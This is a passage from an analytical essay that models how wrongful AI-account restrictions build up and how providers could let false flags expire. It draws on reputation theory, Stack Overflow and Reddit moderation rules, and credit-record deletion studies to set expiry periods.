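The first example counted wrong restrictions in a single year. To see how they build up, let a be the rate at which unrestricted legitimate users become wrongly restricted, and b the rate at which wrongly restricted users get out. If p is the share currently restricted, the numbers entering and leaving balance when:

a · (1 − p) = b · p, which gives p = a / (a + b)

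Starting from zero, the share after t years is:

p(t) = a / (a + b) · (1 − e^(−(a + b)t))

The table uses the same 9.99 million legitimate users and entry rate of 0.2% a year as the first example, and changes only the exit rate. All the inputs are invented.

| Average length of a wrong restriction | b, per year | Wrongly restricted after five years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 6 | 3,300 | 3,300 |
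| 50 months | 0.24 | 58,000 | 83,000 |
| Permanent | 0 | 99,000 | Everyone |

As b approaches zero, the long-run share approaches 100%, however small a is. If users can never leave low-trust status (an absorbing state), a better detector only delays this result. At 0.2% a year, it would take about 350 years to trap half of the legitimate users, so the five-year column is more useful for planning than the long-run share.

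When a is much smaller than b, the share is close to a/b, which is the entry rate multiplied by the average length of a restriction. Halving the time it takes to correct a mistake therefore reduces the number of trapped users by as much as halving the false-positive rate. Some teams will find it easier to shorten that time by hiring reviewers than to improve an already good classifier.

Dashboards that count only active accounts can underestimate the number of trapped legitimate users, because many trapped users give up and delete their accounts. A better method is to have reviewers check a random sample of everyone restricted in a given month, including people who never appealed, and then follow the legitimate users until they regain access or leave.

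### When false flags are not independent

The Poisson results are based on two assumptions that are unrealistic for AI products: that one false flag doesn't change the chance of another, and that everyone with the same number of requests runs the same risk.

The rate of false flags depends heavily on the type of work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5's safeguards at launch switched users to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but on most requests about biology and chemistry. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a similar spread in outside tests, where the model fell back on roughly 8% of tasks in one broad set, while another tester saw it refuse nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures come from blocked requests, which don't necessarily lead to a flag, and test questions aren't typical use,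 but they show that an average is a poor guide to a particular user's risk.

Improvements can be just as uneven. Anthropic's retrained biology classifier, introduced in August, mainly let through more everyday health and educational questions. It still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so a virologist may have noticed little difference. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that a later update cut cybersecurity interventions per session by roughly 60% for some users. If our heavy user's false flags fell by 60%, the five-year risk under a permanent counter would drop from 94% to 43%, but it would stay at 94% for a similar user whose rate didn't change.

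A safeguard can affect little traffic overall but a large share of the requests from a few organisations. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that a safeguard against the development of competing models would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations". If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the interventions, at least 30% of their requests would be affected. These figures are only a forecast, because Anthropic revised the safeguard two days after launch, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026).

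If 90% of heavy users get 0.05 false flags a month and the other 10%, whose work resembles misuse, get 0.55, the average is still 0.1, but the flags are concentrated on the second group. Under a permanent counter, 58% of the first group and practically all of the second would lose their accounts within five years, or 62% overall. That is lower than the 94% when flags are spread evenly, because many of the flags now fall on people who would have lost their accounts anyway.

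With three-month expiry, the risk for the first group falls to at most 3%. At least 99% of the second group still lose their accounts, because they have a 23% chance of three or more flags in any given three months and five years contain 20 such periods. The overall rate drops considerably, to at most 13%, but the security tester from the first section would almost certainly still be trapped. A designer should therefore calculate the risk separately for each main type of work. Later sections cover which groups face more false flags, and whether the stricter filters that follow a restriction cause more of them.

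False flags also come in bursts, because people often rephrase a refused request several times in an afternoon. Suppose our user still averages 0.1 flags a month, but the flags always arrive in threes. One burst is enough to close the account, and the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. Letting flags expire after three months makes no difference, because all three arrive on the same afternoon.

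Counting each burst as one flag solves most of this problem. The user then needs three separate bursts within three months, and the five-year risk drops below 1%. However, someone who makes 50 attempts at a real attack in one afternoon also gets only one flag. A provider can accept that for weak signals and send severe or very persistent cases to a reviewer immediately.

A faulty update can give many people false flags at once. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a July 2026 update to OpenAI's Codex that misclassified ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. If each mistake had counted towards a three-flag limit, a developer who uploaded code once a day could have lost their account before then. OpenAI has also acknowledged that a fault caused its abuse and fraud systems to wrongly limit certain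 Codex accounts. Providers should record which version of the detector produced each flag, so that when they find a fault, they can delete all the flags from that version and recalculate the scores without waiting for appeals.

False flags accumulate across the users of a shared account in the same way. If a company had 200 staff who each used the product like our heavy user, its account would receive 20 false flags a month and reach a limit of three in four or five days, on average. Providers should therefore set thresholds for organisations according to their traffic, or count flags separately for each end user.

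No short formula covers all these effects, so a team should simulate realistic users before launch. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which tests a defence against people who copy a model by collecting its answers, notes that error rates per query may understate the risk to heavy legitimate users. It therefore simulates whole sessions and several kinds of intensive use. The legitimate users who looked most suspicious were people revising for exams with rapid questions about definitions. The 95th percentile of their suspicion scores was 0.57, just under the threshold of 0.6, and none of the simulated profiles set off a false alarm. However, the main simulation used sessions of only 50 queries, and a system that keeps flags for a year needs simulated users who stay for at least that long.

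## Checking whether a restricted user can earn trust back

The estimates in the previous section use the same rate of false flags before and after a restriction. But a restriction can change that rate, cut off the evidence that would clear the user, and weaken the user's reasons to behave well. Any of these effects can keep someone restricted long after the original mistake, even when the rules include a way to lift the restriction.

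### Closer scrutiny produces more flags

Suppose a restricted user regains full access after three months without a flag, and each new flag restarts the clock. If false flags arrive independently at an average rate of λ a month, and the user needs T clean months, the average wait W is:

W = (e^(λT) − 1) / λ

Once the clock starts, the user has probability e^(−λT) of going T months without a flag and getting out. Otherwise, the first flag restarts the clock and the user faces the same average wait, W, again. The average time until the user either gets out or is flagged is (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ, so W = (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ + (1 − e^(−λT)) · W, which rearranges to the formula above.

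A user with 0.1 false flags a month waits about 3.5 months on average, not much more than the minimum. If stricter filters raise the rate to 1 a month, the average wait grows to about 19 months, although the user's behaviour hasn't changed. The specialists described in the previous section, whose work resembles misuse, get 0.55 false flags a month. They would wait just under eight months on average, and more than 200,000 years if stricter filters raised their rate tenfold.

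Allowing a few flags, as Anthropic does with its enhanced filters, helps a lot. If a provider checked each three-month block separately and allowed up to three flags, the user with one false flag a month would pass 65% of the time and wait about 4.6 months on average. But a real abuser could also have the restrictions lifted despite three detected violations in a block.

Providers can reasonably argue for watching restricted users more closely. In the previous section's first example, 31% of restricted users were abusers, compared with 0.1% of all users. A weak signal that is five times as common among abusers as among legitimate users would therefore imply a 0.5% chance of abuse on an ordinary account and a 69% chance on a restricted one. Blocking the restricted user's request may well be sensible. But most of that 69% comes from the original restriction, so a provider that also stores the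 signal as a new flag is counting the same suspicion twice.

A better rule applies two thresholds to the same classifier score. The product blocks requests that cross the strict threshold, but only requests that cross the ordinary one count against the user's exit from low-trust status. The legitimate user's average wait then returns to about 3.5 months, while an abuser who crosses the ordinary threshold twice a month would still wait almost 17 years on average. However, careful abusers, who stay just below the ordinary threshold, also get out sooner.

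A provider can check for this problem without restoring anyone's access by rescoring restricted users' past requests at the ordinary threshold and counting how many of those users would already have completed their clean period.

### A blocked user produces no evidence

Users under stricter filters still send requests that the provider can learn from, but once the provider bans a user, it receives no more requests and learns nothing more about them. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision-maker sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. For example, a bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

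Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, simulated a new bank that expects to profit if borrowers repay at least 70% of its loans. The bank first lends only to people above a chosen credit score, then trains a model on their repayments to decide who gets a loan. Starting cut-offs of 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, led to essentially useless decisions. Each simulation drew 10,000 credit scores, and the researchers found that more data would not have helped. With more lenient cut-offs, the bank could end up with a nearly optimal rule.

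Retraining doesn't necessarily correct a rule that starts out too strict. Kilbertus and colleagues consider a learning method that starts with a cut-off stricter than the best one and repeatedly updates it using data only from the people it accepted. If no update ever admits anyone whom the previous rule rejected, the system can't reach the best rule. More generally, if the chance of an update admitting such people is at most δₜ in round t, the chance of having found the best rule by round T is less than the sum of those δₜ. Methods that change a rule only in response to observed errors are especially likely to get stuck. Once the rule makes no errors on accepted users, such a method stops updating it, however many of the rejected users were harmless.

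The proof leaves recovery possible in some cases. A model's predictions might be correct even for people it has never observed. An AI provider also usually has a banned user's earlier conversations, and reviewers can reread them to find out whether the original flag was wrong, though old conversations don't show how a user who did break a rule would behave now.

Kilbertus and colleagues propose an exploring policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. Not every decision has to be random, and a fixed rule such as accepting "every n-th" case can also work. They prove that data from such a policy is enough, in principle, to get as close as desired to the best rule, provided the decision-maker weights each outcome by one divided by the person's chance of acceptance. If a provider restores one banned user in 50, each restored user counts as 50 people when the provider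 combines the results with data on ordinary accounts. Such large weights make estimates from very small samples unreliable.

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) relates the same difficulty to bandit problems, in which a gambler learns how well a slot machine pays only by playing it. Restoring a banned abuser's access to see how they behave may harm other people, not just lose money, so it is easier to justify after spam than after cyberattacks.

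### A bad reputation can remove the reason to behave well

So far, this section has treated the user's behaviour as fixed. *The Reputation Trap* (Levine, 2021) models people who respond to how others treat them. A long-lived player, here the account holder, decides each period whether to behave well, which takes effort. At the same time, other players, who each take part for only one period, decide whether to deal with the account holder. They want to do so only if the account holder makes the effort.

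In the model, some account holders always behave well, some never do, and "normal" ones weigh what they would gain and lose. These types rarely change. If other players deal with the account holder, everyone learns how that person behaved. If they stay away, the behaviour, good or bad, becomes known only with probability π. Newcomers see only the latest signal, which can be good, bad or missing. They treat a missing signal as a bad sign because it means earlier players stayed away.

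Let being trusted be worth 1 per period, let c be the cost of behaving well, and let δ be the probability that the account holder stays for another period. For a normal person, the effort is worthwhile if:

δp(1 − c) > (1 − δ)c

Here p is the chance that good behaviour leads to a good reputation. It equals 1 for someone whom others already trust and π for someone they don't. This produces three cases:

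| Cost of behaving well | What a normal person does |
|---|---|
| c > δ | Never makes the effort |
| δπ / (1 − δ + δπ) < c < δ | Protects a good reputation but doesn't try to repair a bad one |
| c < δπ / (1 − δ + δπ) | Always makes the effort |

The middle row shows the reputation trap. With δ = 0.9, c = 0.5 and π = 0.05, a trusted person behaves well because c is below 0.9. An identical person with a bad reputation doesn't, because the effort would be worthwhile only if c were below 0.31. Levine proves that if types change rarely enough, the trap is the only equilibrium at these values, meaning the only outcome in which nobody gains by acting differently. Raising π above about 0.11 would make the effort worthwhile again.

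For an account system, this is an argument for making good behaviour easier to see. Making it less burdensome would also help. A spammer can behave well by stopping, but a wrongly flagged security tester might have to avoid every request that looks like an attack. The tester's burden, c, could be close to the full value of the service, so a promise to restore access after three quiet months would offer little.

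Levine assumes that people deal with a series of strangers who see only the latest signal, but an AI provider keeps records and can commit to a published rule, which gives users a more reliable reward for good behaviour. Levine also notes that the trap disappears if people decide how to behave after learning whether others will deal with them. A provider should therefore tell users when it restricts them or restores their access, so that they can respond.

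One objection to making trust easy to regain is that the fear of losing it for a long time may keep people honest. Hauser, in *Censorship and reputation*, describes an earlier model in which a firm must sometimes fall into a reputation trap for its incentives to be credible. Hauser's own model avoids this by giving the firm a limited ability to hide bad reviews, so that a few early ones don't ruin it. Constantly hiding reviews costs more than providing good service, so the firm still has a reason to invest in quality. The closest equivalent for AI accounts would be to disregard only one or two early flags for minor violations. This is a theoretical argument about firms, and a provider would need to test how well it applies to its own users.

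### How Stack Overflow and Reddit let users recover

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, stops people from asking questions after they post too many poor ones. Under the rules in Stack Exchange's *question bans*, which also cover Stack Overflow's sister sites, the system lifts a ban automatically once a user's good contributions outweigh the poor questions. Banned users can improve their old questions and can still comment and vote. The company doesn't lift these bans on request.

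Anyone who can't improve their old questions may ask a new one six months after their last. The ban returns as soon as they post it, but that question alone can be enough to end the ban. This closely resembles the exploring policy that Kilbertus and colleagues recommend, because even users with very poor records get a chance to produce new evidence. However, it is slow. If each question had a 25% chance of ending the ban, the average wait would be two years.

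Users banned from asking questions on Stack Exchange can post a new one every six months, but this may be unlikely to restore their access. According to a user's 2019 comment on Stack Exchange's discussion site, the new question needs a positive overall score, so a decent question that nobody votes on wouldn't help. The community FAQ lists other obstacles: the filter's exact formula is secret, poor posts can still count after the user deletes them, and the filter can affect people who share an internet address with a banned user. Bans on answering never expire and don't include this six-monthly chance.

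Other users can't see who has a question ban, so they judge the new question without knowing the author's record. This avoids part of the scrutiny problem, and AI providers could copy it by hiding an account's history from the reviewer who decides whether a new request broke the rules.

Reddit, a network of discussion forums, gives every account a hidden Contributor Quality Score with five levels, from "Lowest" to "Highest". According to McConnaughey's *Understanding Reddit’s Contributor Quality Score (CQS)*, Reddit bases the score on past actions, network and location signals, and account security, such as whether the user has verified an email address. Forum moderators can use the score to hold back or remove posts from low-scoring accounts.

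Reddit's pilot reduced the share of automated actions that moderators undid by 43 percentage points compared with older limits based on account age and karma (points from other users' votes), according to McConnaughey. That suggests fewer mistakes, but moderators may also have been less willing to overrule a score they trusted. A later tool, the Reputation Filter, builds on the score, and Reddit reports that moderators reverse its removals less often than those based on karma and account age.

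Recovery on Reddit is probably easier than on Stack Overflow in one respect, because the score changes with recent activity and people can take part in forums that don't filter by it. But a post that a filter removes before anyone reads it can't earn votes or replies. Users also can't see their score, so they may not know they need to improve it. A low score can also affect other functions, since Reddit made a high score one of the default conditions for ordinary users to edit a forum's wiki pages.

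Reddit is changing this system. In August 2026, it acknowledged that new users can face "invisible barriers like account age and karma thresholds", as quoted in Social Media Today's *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (2026). The company wants forums to rely less on these limits as its detection improves. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) adds that new AI tools will eventually replace the enforcement functions of AutoModerator, the program through which moderators apply the quality score. Judging posts by their content should help people with little or no history, if the new tools don't make more mistakes.

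Both sites leave some functions open to people they distrust. An AI provider could let a restricted user keep ordinary writing help, translation and basic coding while it blocks advanced cybersecurity work. The user would lose less, and the provider would still get evidence of how they behave. As the previous section explained, harmless requests are weak evidence against a serious suspicion. Good conduct in low-risk functions should therefore count fully towards ending a restriction for spam, but only partly towards restoring access to dangerous capabilities.

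People may also change their behaviour to score better. Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on the social network X, requires new contributors to rate other people's notes before they can write their own. Contributors earn credit when their ratings match a note's eventual status. Writers lose the ability to submit notes if at least three of their last five end up labelled "Not Helpful". *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) warns that such rules may push contributors towards the expected majority view. In an AI product, a legitimate researcher might avoid a sensitive subject, and the provider would wrongly conclude that its restriction had worked.

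### Running a trial restoration

To find out how banned users would behave now, a provider has to let some of them back in. It should choose them at random, because people who appeal may differ from those who give up. It should exclude users whose violations were too severe (a later section covers these) and keep the most dangerous capabilities switched off during the trial. The figures below are an example for one type of minor violation, such as spam.

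The main outcome is the 90-day reoffence rate among returning users. Reviewers should confirm each violation without knowing whether the account belongs to the trial. They should also check a random sample of unflagged conversations, because the classifier will miss some violations. A comparison group would show how many violations the same reviewers find among users who do similar work and have never been banned.

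Before the trial starts, the provider needs to decide what reoffence rate it can accept. If restoring a user who behaves well is worth B, and restoring one who reoffends costs H, restoring the whole group is worthwhile when the reoffence rate is below:

B / (B + H)

If a reoffence does nine times as much harm as a successful restoration does good, the highest acceptable reoffence rate is 10%. Setting this limit in advance makes it harder to reinterpret a disappointing result afterwards.

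The required sample size for estimating a rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is approximately:

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

For an expected reoffence rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, this gives 457 users, or about 460. Many banned users won't return. If only 40% do, the provider has to restore 1,150 accounts to observe 460 people. It needs a sample this size for each type of violation it wants to judge separately.

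The provider should first restore 250 accounts, and about 100 of those users would return. If 12 or more of them reoffend within 90 days, it should stop. Otherwise, it should restore the remaining 900 accounts. At the end, it should restore everyone in the group if no more than 33 of the 460 returning users have reoffended. With 33 reoffenders, the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval for the reoffending rate is just below the 10% limit.

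| True reoffence rate | Chance of stopping after the first 100 | Chance of restoring everyone at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | About 98% |
| 10% | 30% | About 2% |
| 20% | 99% | Almost zero |

A single severe violation should also pause the trial, however low the overall violation rate. The provider can then check whether the trial made the violation possible or whether it could also have happened on an ordinary account.

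Even in a successful trial, if the true rate of repeat violations is 5%, about 23 returning users would break the rules again and might harm other people. The trial also treats people in the same position differently, since some regain access months before others. That is easier to defend if nobody loses access because of the trial and the provider promptly restores the rest of the group when the results are good.

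The measured rate may be too low if restored users behave unusually well while they know the provider is watching. A second check after a year, under normal monitoring, would help detect this. The provider could also keep restoring one in every 50 newly banned users in the eligible groups, because both the detector and the methods of abuse will change.

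## Setting how long a flag should count: evidence from credit and criminal records

A provider that lets flags expire has to decide how long they should last. Credit records are good evidence for this decision because the law often fixes when a bad record disappears, regardless of how the borrower has behaved since.

### How long credit records last

US credit bureaus, which compile people's borrowing records and sell them to lenders, must remove a bankruptcy after ten years and other negative items after seven, according to *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market* (Musto, 2004). *Bad Credit, No Problem* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019) lists limits of three years for most negative records in Sweden, six in the United Kingdom and Canada, and 15 in Brazil. In Finland and Norway, bureaus removed a record as soon as the person paid, *Should Defaults Be Forgotten* (Bos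 and Nakamura, 2014) reports.

Bos and Nakamura take this spread as a sign that countries don't agree on the best length, so an AI provider has little reason to copy the seven-year figure. An AI provider also learns about its users faster than a lender does. Someone repaying one loan makes 84 monthly payments in seven years, while the heavy user from the earlier examples sends 84 requests in little more than a day. A harmless request is much weaker evidence than a payment, but the provider should still learn a good deal from a few months of regular use.

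The US limits apply only to what credit bureaus report. Musto points out that a bank can apparently still refuse a customer over a 12-year-old bankruptcy in its own records. An AI provider is in a similar position to the bank because it observed the flagged activity itself. Credit law is therefore a better model for how long companies may share suspicions with each other than for how long one company should keep its own.

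The Finnish and Norwegian rule is easier to adapt. Some flags have a cause the user can fix, such as a stolen password or a connected tool that the provider forbids. The provider could remove those flags as soon as the user fixes the problem.

### What borrowers did after their records disappeared

Musto followed about 44,000 Americans whose credit reports showed a bankruptcy in July 1994 and 20,000 whose reports didn't. Because the law sets the date when a bankruptcy is removed from a report, a sudden rise in someone's credit score at that point probably comes from the removal and not from a change in their finances.

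People whose credit had already recovered well gained the most when the bankruptcy record disappeared. That year, former bankrupts with scores between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the comparison group moved past another 19% of that group. Total credit card limits rose by about $1,800 for the highest-scoring filers and hardly at all for the lowest-scoring ones. An old flag can have the same effect on an AI account. Removing it changes little for a user with several other problems on record, but for a user with two clean years, the flag may be the only thing still blocking full access.

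Musto also found that the improvement didn't last. Among 96 people whose bankruptcies had a known removal month, the gain in credit scores was gone within a year, and by 18 months their scores were about ten points lower than their earlier scores predicted. In a larger group of 2,888, people owed about $8,200 more than predicted by September 1997 and were more likely to be behind on a payment. Musto concludes that lenders gave these people too much credit because they could no longer see the bankruptcy.

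Dobbie and colleagues repeated the test with more people and a better comparison group, using two types of US bankruptcy. Under Chapter 13, people repay part of their debt, and credit bureaus voluntarily remove the record after seven years. Under Chapter 7, people give up some of their property instead, and the record stays for ten years. Between the seventh and tenth years, Chapter 7 filers show roughly what would have happened to Chapter 13 filers if their records had stayed.

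The credit data covered about 300,000 people. Removing the record raised credit scores by about nine points in the first year. After three years, card limits were $1,328 higher, an increase of almost half, and card balances were $781 higher. The gain in scores had shrunk to about two points by then, but Dobbie and colleagues found no lasting harm. They suggest that Musto's result may be specific to the people and period he studied.

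The later study deserves more weight because it compares people who filed for bankruptcy with others who also filed, whereas Musto's long-term tests compare them with people who had never filed. Musto's finding also probably doesn't apply to AI accounts. The harm it describes came from debt, which builds up as lenders offer more credit, and regaining access to an AI model doesn't create a debt that the user might fail to repay.

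A second result from Dobbie and colleagues is more useful to a designer. The researchers could still see recently removed bankruptcies that new lenders and employers couldn't, so they tested what these "hidden" records predicted:

- **Credit cards:** over the next three years, people with a hidden bankruptcy were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a card than people with similar earlier scores and no bankruptcy, 19.3% of whom fell behind.
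- **Jobs:** a hidden bankruptcy said almost nothing about whether someone would still be in the same job three years later.

Removing the records also had almost no effect on employment. Using tax data on about 3.5 million people, Dobbie and colleagues ruled out an employment gain of more than about 0.4 percentage points after three years.

The credit card result shows that a record can still predict trouble on the day it expires, so choosing an expiry period means choosing how much remaining risk to accept. The jobs result is a reason not to use a record for every purpose. For example, a provider should check that old spam flags predict biology misuse before letting them affect someone's access to biology answers.

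### What changed when Sweden shortened the period

Until October 2003, Sweden's leading credit bureau deleted old records once a year, in December, so a missed payment stayed on file for almost four years if it happened in January and about three if it happened in December. The bureau then began deleting each record exactly three years after its date, which cut the average time on file from 42 months to 36.

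Bos and Nakamura compared people on either side of the change. One group's records had lasted three years and five months on average, and the other's exactly three years. In a random sample of 263 people, they found no clear difference in how often the groups defaulted again. In a sample of about 4,600 people who had borrowed from pawnshops, those with the shorter records got new default records at a rate about 15% higher over the next two years.

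Both groups faced the same three-year rule from then on, so this isn't clear evidence that a shorter penalty deters people less. Bos and Nakamura suggest that people judge the length of a penalty from their own experience of it. They also mention that a longer wait may filter out more of the risky borrowers, because people who default again while they wait don't get a clean record. A provider that compares two expiry periods should expect this filtering effect too. It can separate the two explanations by starting its count for everyone on the date of the original flag.

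Lenders became somewhat stricter after the change because a clean record was now less informative. Total unsecured borrowing still continued to grow, and people in the random sample were slightly less likely to default than before. Bos and Nakamura therefore can't rule out that the shorter period was better overall. According to the 2012 version of *Should Defaults Be Forgotten*, fewer than 27% of people defaulted again within two years after their default record was removed.

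Scores in Sweden also stayed better for at least two years after removal, unlike in Musto's study. Bos and Nakamura think this may be because many Swedish records come from forgotten bills, legal disputes and parking tickets, which are weaker evidence of a person's character than a bankruptcy is. Flags on AI accounts are probably closer to the Swedish records, because they include many accidents and detector errors.

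When a Swede's last negative record disappeared, their estimated chance of default fell by 14 percentage points on average, compared with only two points when other records remained. If an AI provider treats any active flag as a reason for caution, users with several flags regain little until the last one expires. This is another reason to count a burst of flags as one, with a single expiry date.

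### How deleting records can hurt people with clean ones

In February 2012, a new law in Chile made credit bureaus stop reporting the existing defaults of 2.8 million people, about 21% of adults. It covered everyone whose defaults totaled less than 2.5 million pesos, or roughly $5,000.

Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, trained one model to predict bank defaults with the deleted records and another to predict them without. They then compared three groups of borrowers:

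| Predicted risk without the records | Who was typically in the group | Change in borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Poorer people with defaults and little borrowing history | Up 11.8% |
| Higher | Similar people with no defaults | Down 6.4% |
| Unchanged | People with larger loans and more bank defaults | Used as the baseline |

Predicted risk rose for more people than it fell for, so total borrowing across the first two groups dropped by 3.5%. The median interest rate on small loans also rose, from 26% to about 31%. Seth Zimmerman, one of the researchers, said in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help".

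The same thing could happen to AI accounts. Suppose 10,000 people use a product for security testing, and 500 of them have an old flag. In a given year, 4% of the flagged users and 0.5% of the others misuse the product. If the provider deletes the flags, it has to assign everyone the average risk of 0.675%. That is 35% higher than the true risk of the 9,500 users without flags. If the provider asks for an identity check whenever the estimated risk exceeds 0.6%, all 9,500 now have to take one.

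Letting flags expire should usually do less harm to people with clean records than the Chilean law did. That law deleted recent defaults as well as old ones, while an expiry rule removes a flag only after it has lost much of its value as a warning. An AI provider can also see what each person is doing now, so it depends less on old records than a bank does. New users are the most exposed because the provider knows little else about them. A provider should check whether users who have never had a flag face more blocks or checks after it introduces expiry. Deleting flags because a detector was faulty shouldn't cause this problem, since those flags carried little information.

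### When forgetting improves behaviour

Deleting records affects what lenders know and how people behave. *Bankruptcy* (Elul and Gottardi, 2015) analyses both effects in a model of repeated borrowing. Bos and Nakamura use this model to interpret the Swedish results.

In the model, safe borrowers always repay. Risky borrowers repay with probability πₕ if they make a costly effort and with a lower probability, πₗ, if they don't. Lenders can't tell the two types apart until someone defaults. They forget a default with probability q. If they remember it, they never lend to that person again. For people with clean records, lenders break even when the amount due on each unit borrowed is:

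r = 1 / (p + (1 − p)(e · πₕ + (1 − e) · πₗ))

Here p is the share of safe borrowers among people with the same clean history, and e is 1 if the risky borrowers make the effort and 0 if they don't. If p = 0.8, πₕ = 0.9 and πₗ = 0.5, interest is about 2% when risky borrowers make the effort and 11% when they don't.

More forgetting has two opposite effects. It weakens the original deterrent, because a default is less likely to have consequences. But it also returns some risky borrowers to a group made up mostly of safe ones, where cheap credit gives them something worth protecting. The best value of q depends on how costly the effort is:

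- **Low cost:** lenders should forget as often as they can without making people careless.
- **Medium cost:** some forgetting is typically best.
- **High cost:** risky borrowers never make the effort, so lenders should forget nothing.

A simplified version for AI accounts shows how false flags change the balance. Suppose full access is worth 1 a month to a user who behaves well, and the user stays from one month to the next with probability δ. Each month brings a false flag with probability f. A flag leads to a permanent ban unless the provider forgets it, which happens with probability q. The expected value of the account, V, and the expected loss from breaking the rules and getting a flag, L, are:

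V = 1 / (1 − δ + δf(1 − q))
L = δ(1 − q)V

The table uses δ = 0.99 and invented rates of false flags.

| Monthly chance of a false flag | Flags forgotten | Value of the account, V | Loss from a flag, L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| 10% | Half | 16.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.1% | None | 91.0 | 90.1 |
| 0.1% | Half | 95.3 | 47.2 |

For someone who often gets false flags, forgetting half of them raises the account's value by 83% and weakens the deterrent by only 8%. The account was likely to end in a ban anyway, so the user had little to lose. For someone who almost never gets a false flag, the same policy nearly halves the deterrent and raises the account's value by less than 5%. Expiry is therefore most worthwhile for the least reliable types of flag.

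This reasoning applies only to people who want to keep their accounts. An attacker who opens an account for one attack and then abandons it loses nothing when the provider bans it, so L doesn't deter them. These attackers resemble the high-cost borrowers in the model, for whom forgetting has no benefit.

In their 2007 version, Elul and Gottardi add that no lender would willingly forget, so the government has to enforce the rule. AI providers have a similar incentive to keep old flags. If a restored user causes harm, the provider may be blamed, whereas losing one legitimate customer costs it very little. Publishing an expiry date and applying it automatically would help, because staff would then need a reason to extend a restriction rather than to end it.

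### Measuring when an old flag stops mattering

Criminologists have asked when an old offence stops being useful information for an employer. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, start from the observation that the risk of a new offence falls the longer a person goes without one. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Potential for Redemption in Employment in an Era of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2011), they test whether the person is still more likely to commit a crime than similar people of the same age in the general population.

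An AI provider could draw the same curve for flagged accounts. For each month k after a flag, it would calculate:

h(k) = accounts with their first new confirmed violation in month k ÷ accounts still active and clean at the start of month k

It would then calculate the same monthly rate, h₀, for never-flagged users with similar work, usage levels and account ages. The difference between h(k) and h₀ is the extra risk that the old flag still predicts.

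The provider needs to apply the same detection threshold to both groups, since the previous section showed that stricter filters can produce more flags by themselves. It should also exclude inactive accounts, because including them would make the flagged group look safer than it is. Banned users don't appear in the data, so the provider has to estimate their curve by restoring access on a trial basis.

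The curve can fall even if nobody's behaviour changes, because the people who break the rules again drop out of the clean group. Suppose that 30% of flagged users are abusers and that the provider confirms a violation by each abuser in 20% of months. The other 70% did nothing wrong and have a 0.1% chance of a violation each month, the same as ordinary users. The risk for people who are still clean then falls as follows:

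| Clean months so far | Abusers among those still clean | Chance of a violation next month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 18% | 3.7% |
| 6 | 10% | 2.1% |
| 12 | 2.9% | 0.68% |
| 24 | 0.2% | 0.14% |

The risk approaches that of ordinary users but never reaches it, so the provider has to decide how close is close enough. If it accepts twice the ordinary risk, or 0.2% a month, these users need about 20 clean months.

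That number depends heavily on how reliable the flag was and how often abusers give themselves away:

| Share of flags that are correct | Clean months needed if abusers are caught in 20% of months | Clean months needed if abusers are caught in 5% of months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 | 19 |
| 30% | 20 | 61 |
| 90% | 34 | 121 |

Good behaviour quickly clears someone suspected of spam, because real spammers rarely stay quiet for long. It is much weaker evidence of innocence when the suspected misuse is rare or well hidden. These figures are based on the assumption that abusers never stop. If some do, the risk falls faster than the figures show, which is another reason to measure the curve instead of relying on a model.

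The choice of comparison group is open to dispute. *Redeemed Compared to Whom?* gives the example of two people who have each gone ten years without an arrest, one convicted at 20 and the other at 30. The usual method compares the first with 30-year-olds and the second with 40-year-olds. Since arrests become less common with age, the older person must meet a stricter standard.

The same problem arises if a provider compares security testers only with other security testers. If misuse is more common in that group, its members can pose more risk than a translator and still pass. Comparing everyone with the average user would be too strict on testers, because they get more false flags. A provider could solve both problems by measuring how much extra risk a flag predicts among similar users, then applying the same limit on harm to everyone.

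### Choosing an expiry period

A provider can turn the curve into an expiry date by keeping a flag active only while:

(h(k) − h₀) · H · g > C

Here H is the harm from one violation, g is the share of that harm which keeping the flag prevents, and C is the average monthly cost of the flag to the people who have it. With C = 1, g = 0.5 and the risks from the 30% example above, the results are:

| Harm from one violation, H | Example | Expiry |
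|---|---|---|
| 50 | Spam | 3 months |
| 1,000 | Fraud against several people | 17 months |
| 100,000 | A damaging cyberattack | 38 months |

The harm in the last row is 2,000 times that in the first, but the expiry period is only about 13 times as long. After three years without a violation, hardly anyone left in this group is an abuser. The result would be very different for misuse that is harder to detect, as the previous table showed.

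In practice, the work might go like this:

1. **Group the flags.** Separate them by type of violation and by strength of evidence. A classifier's unreviewed guess needs a shorter period than a violation that a reviewer has confirmed.
2. **Draw a curve for each group.** A new product has no data, so its team can start with estimates like those above and replace them as evidence comes in. It should try several values for each input, since the answer may change by years.
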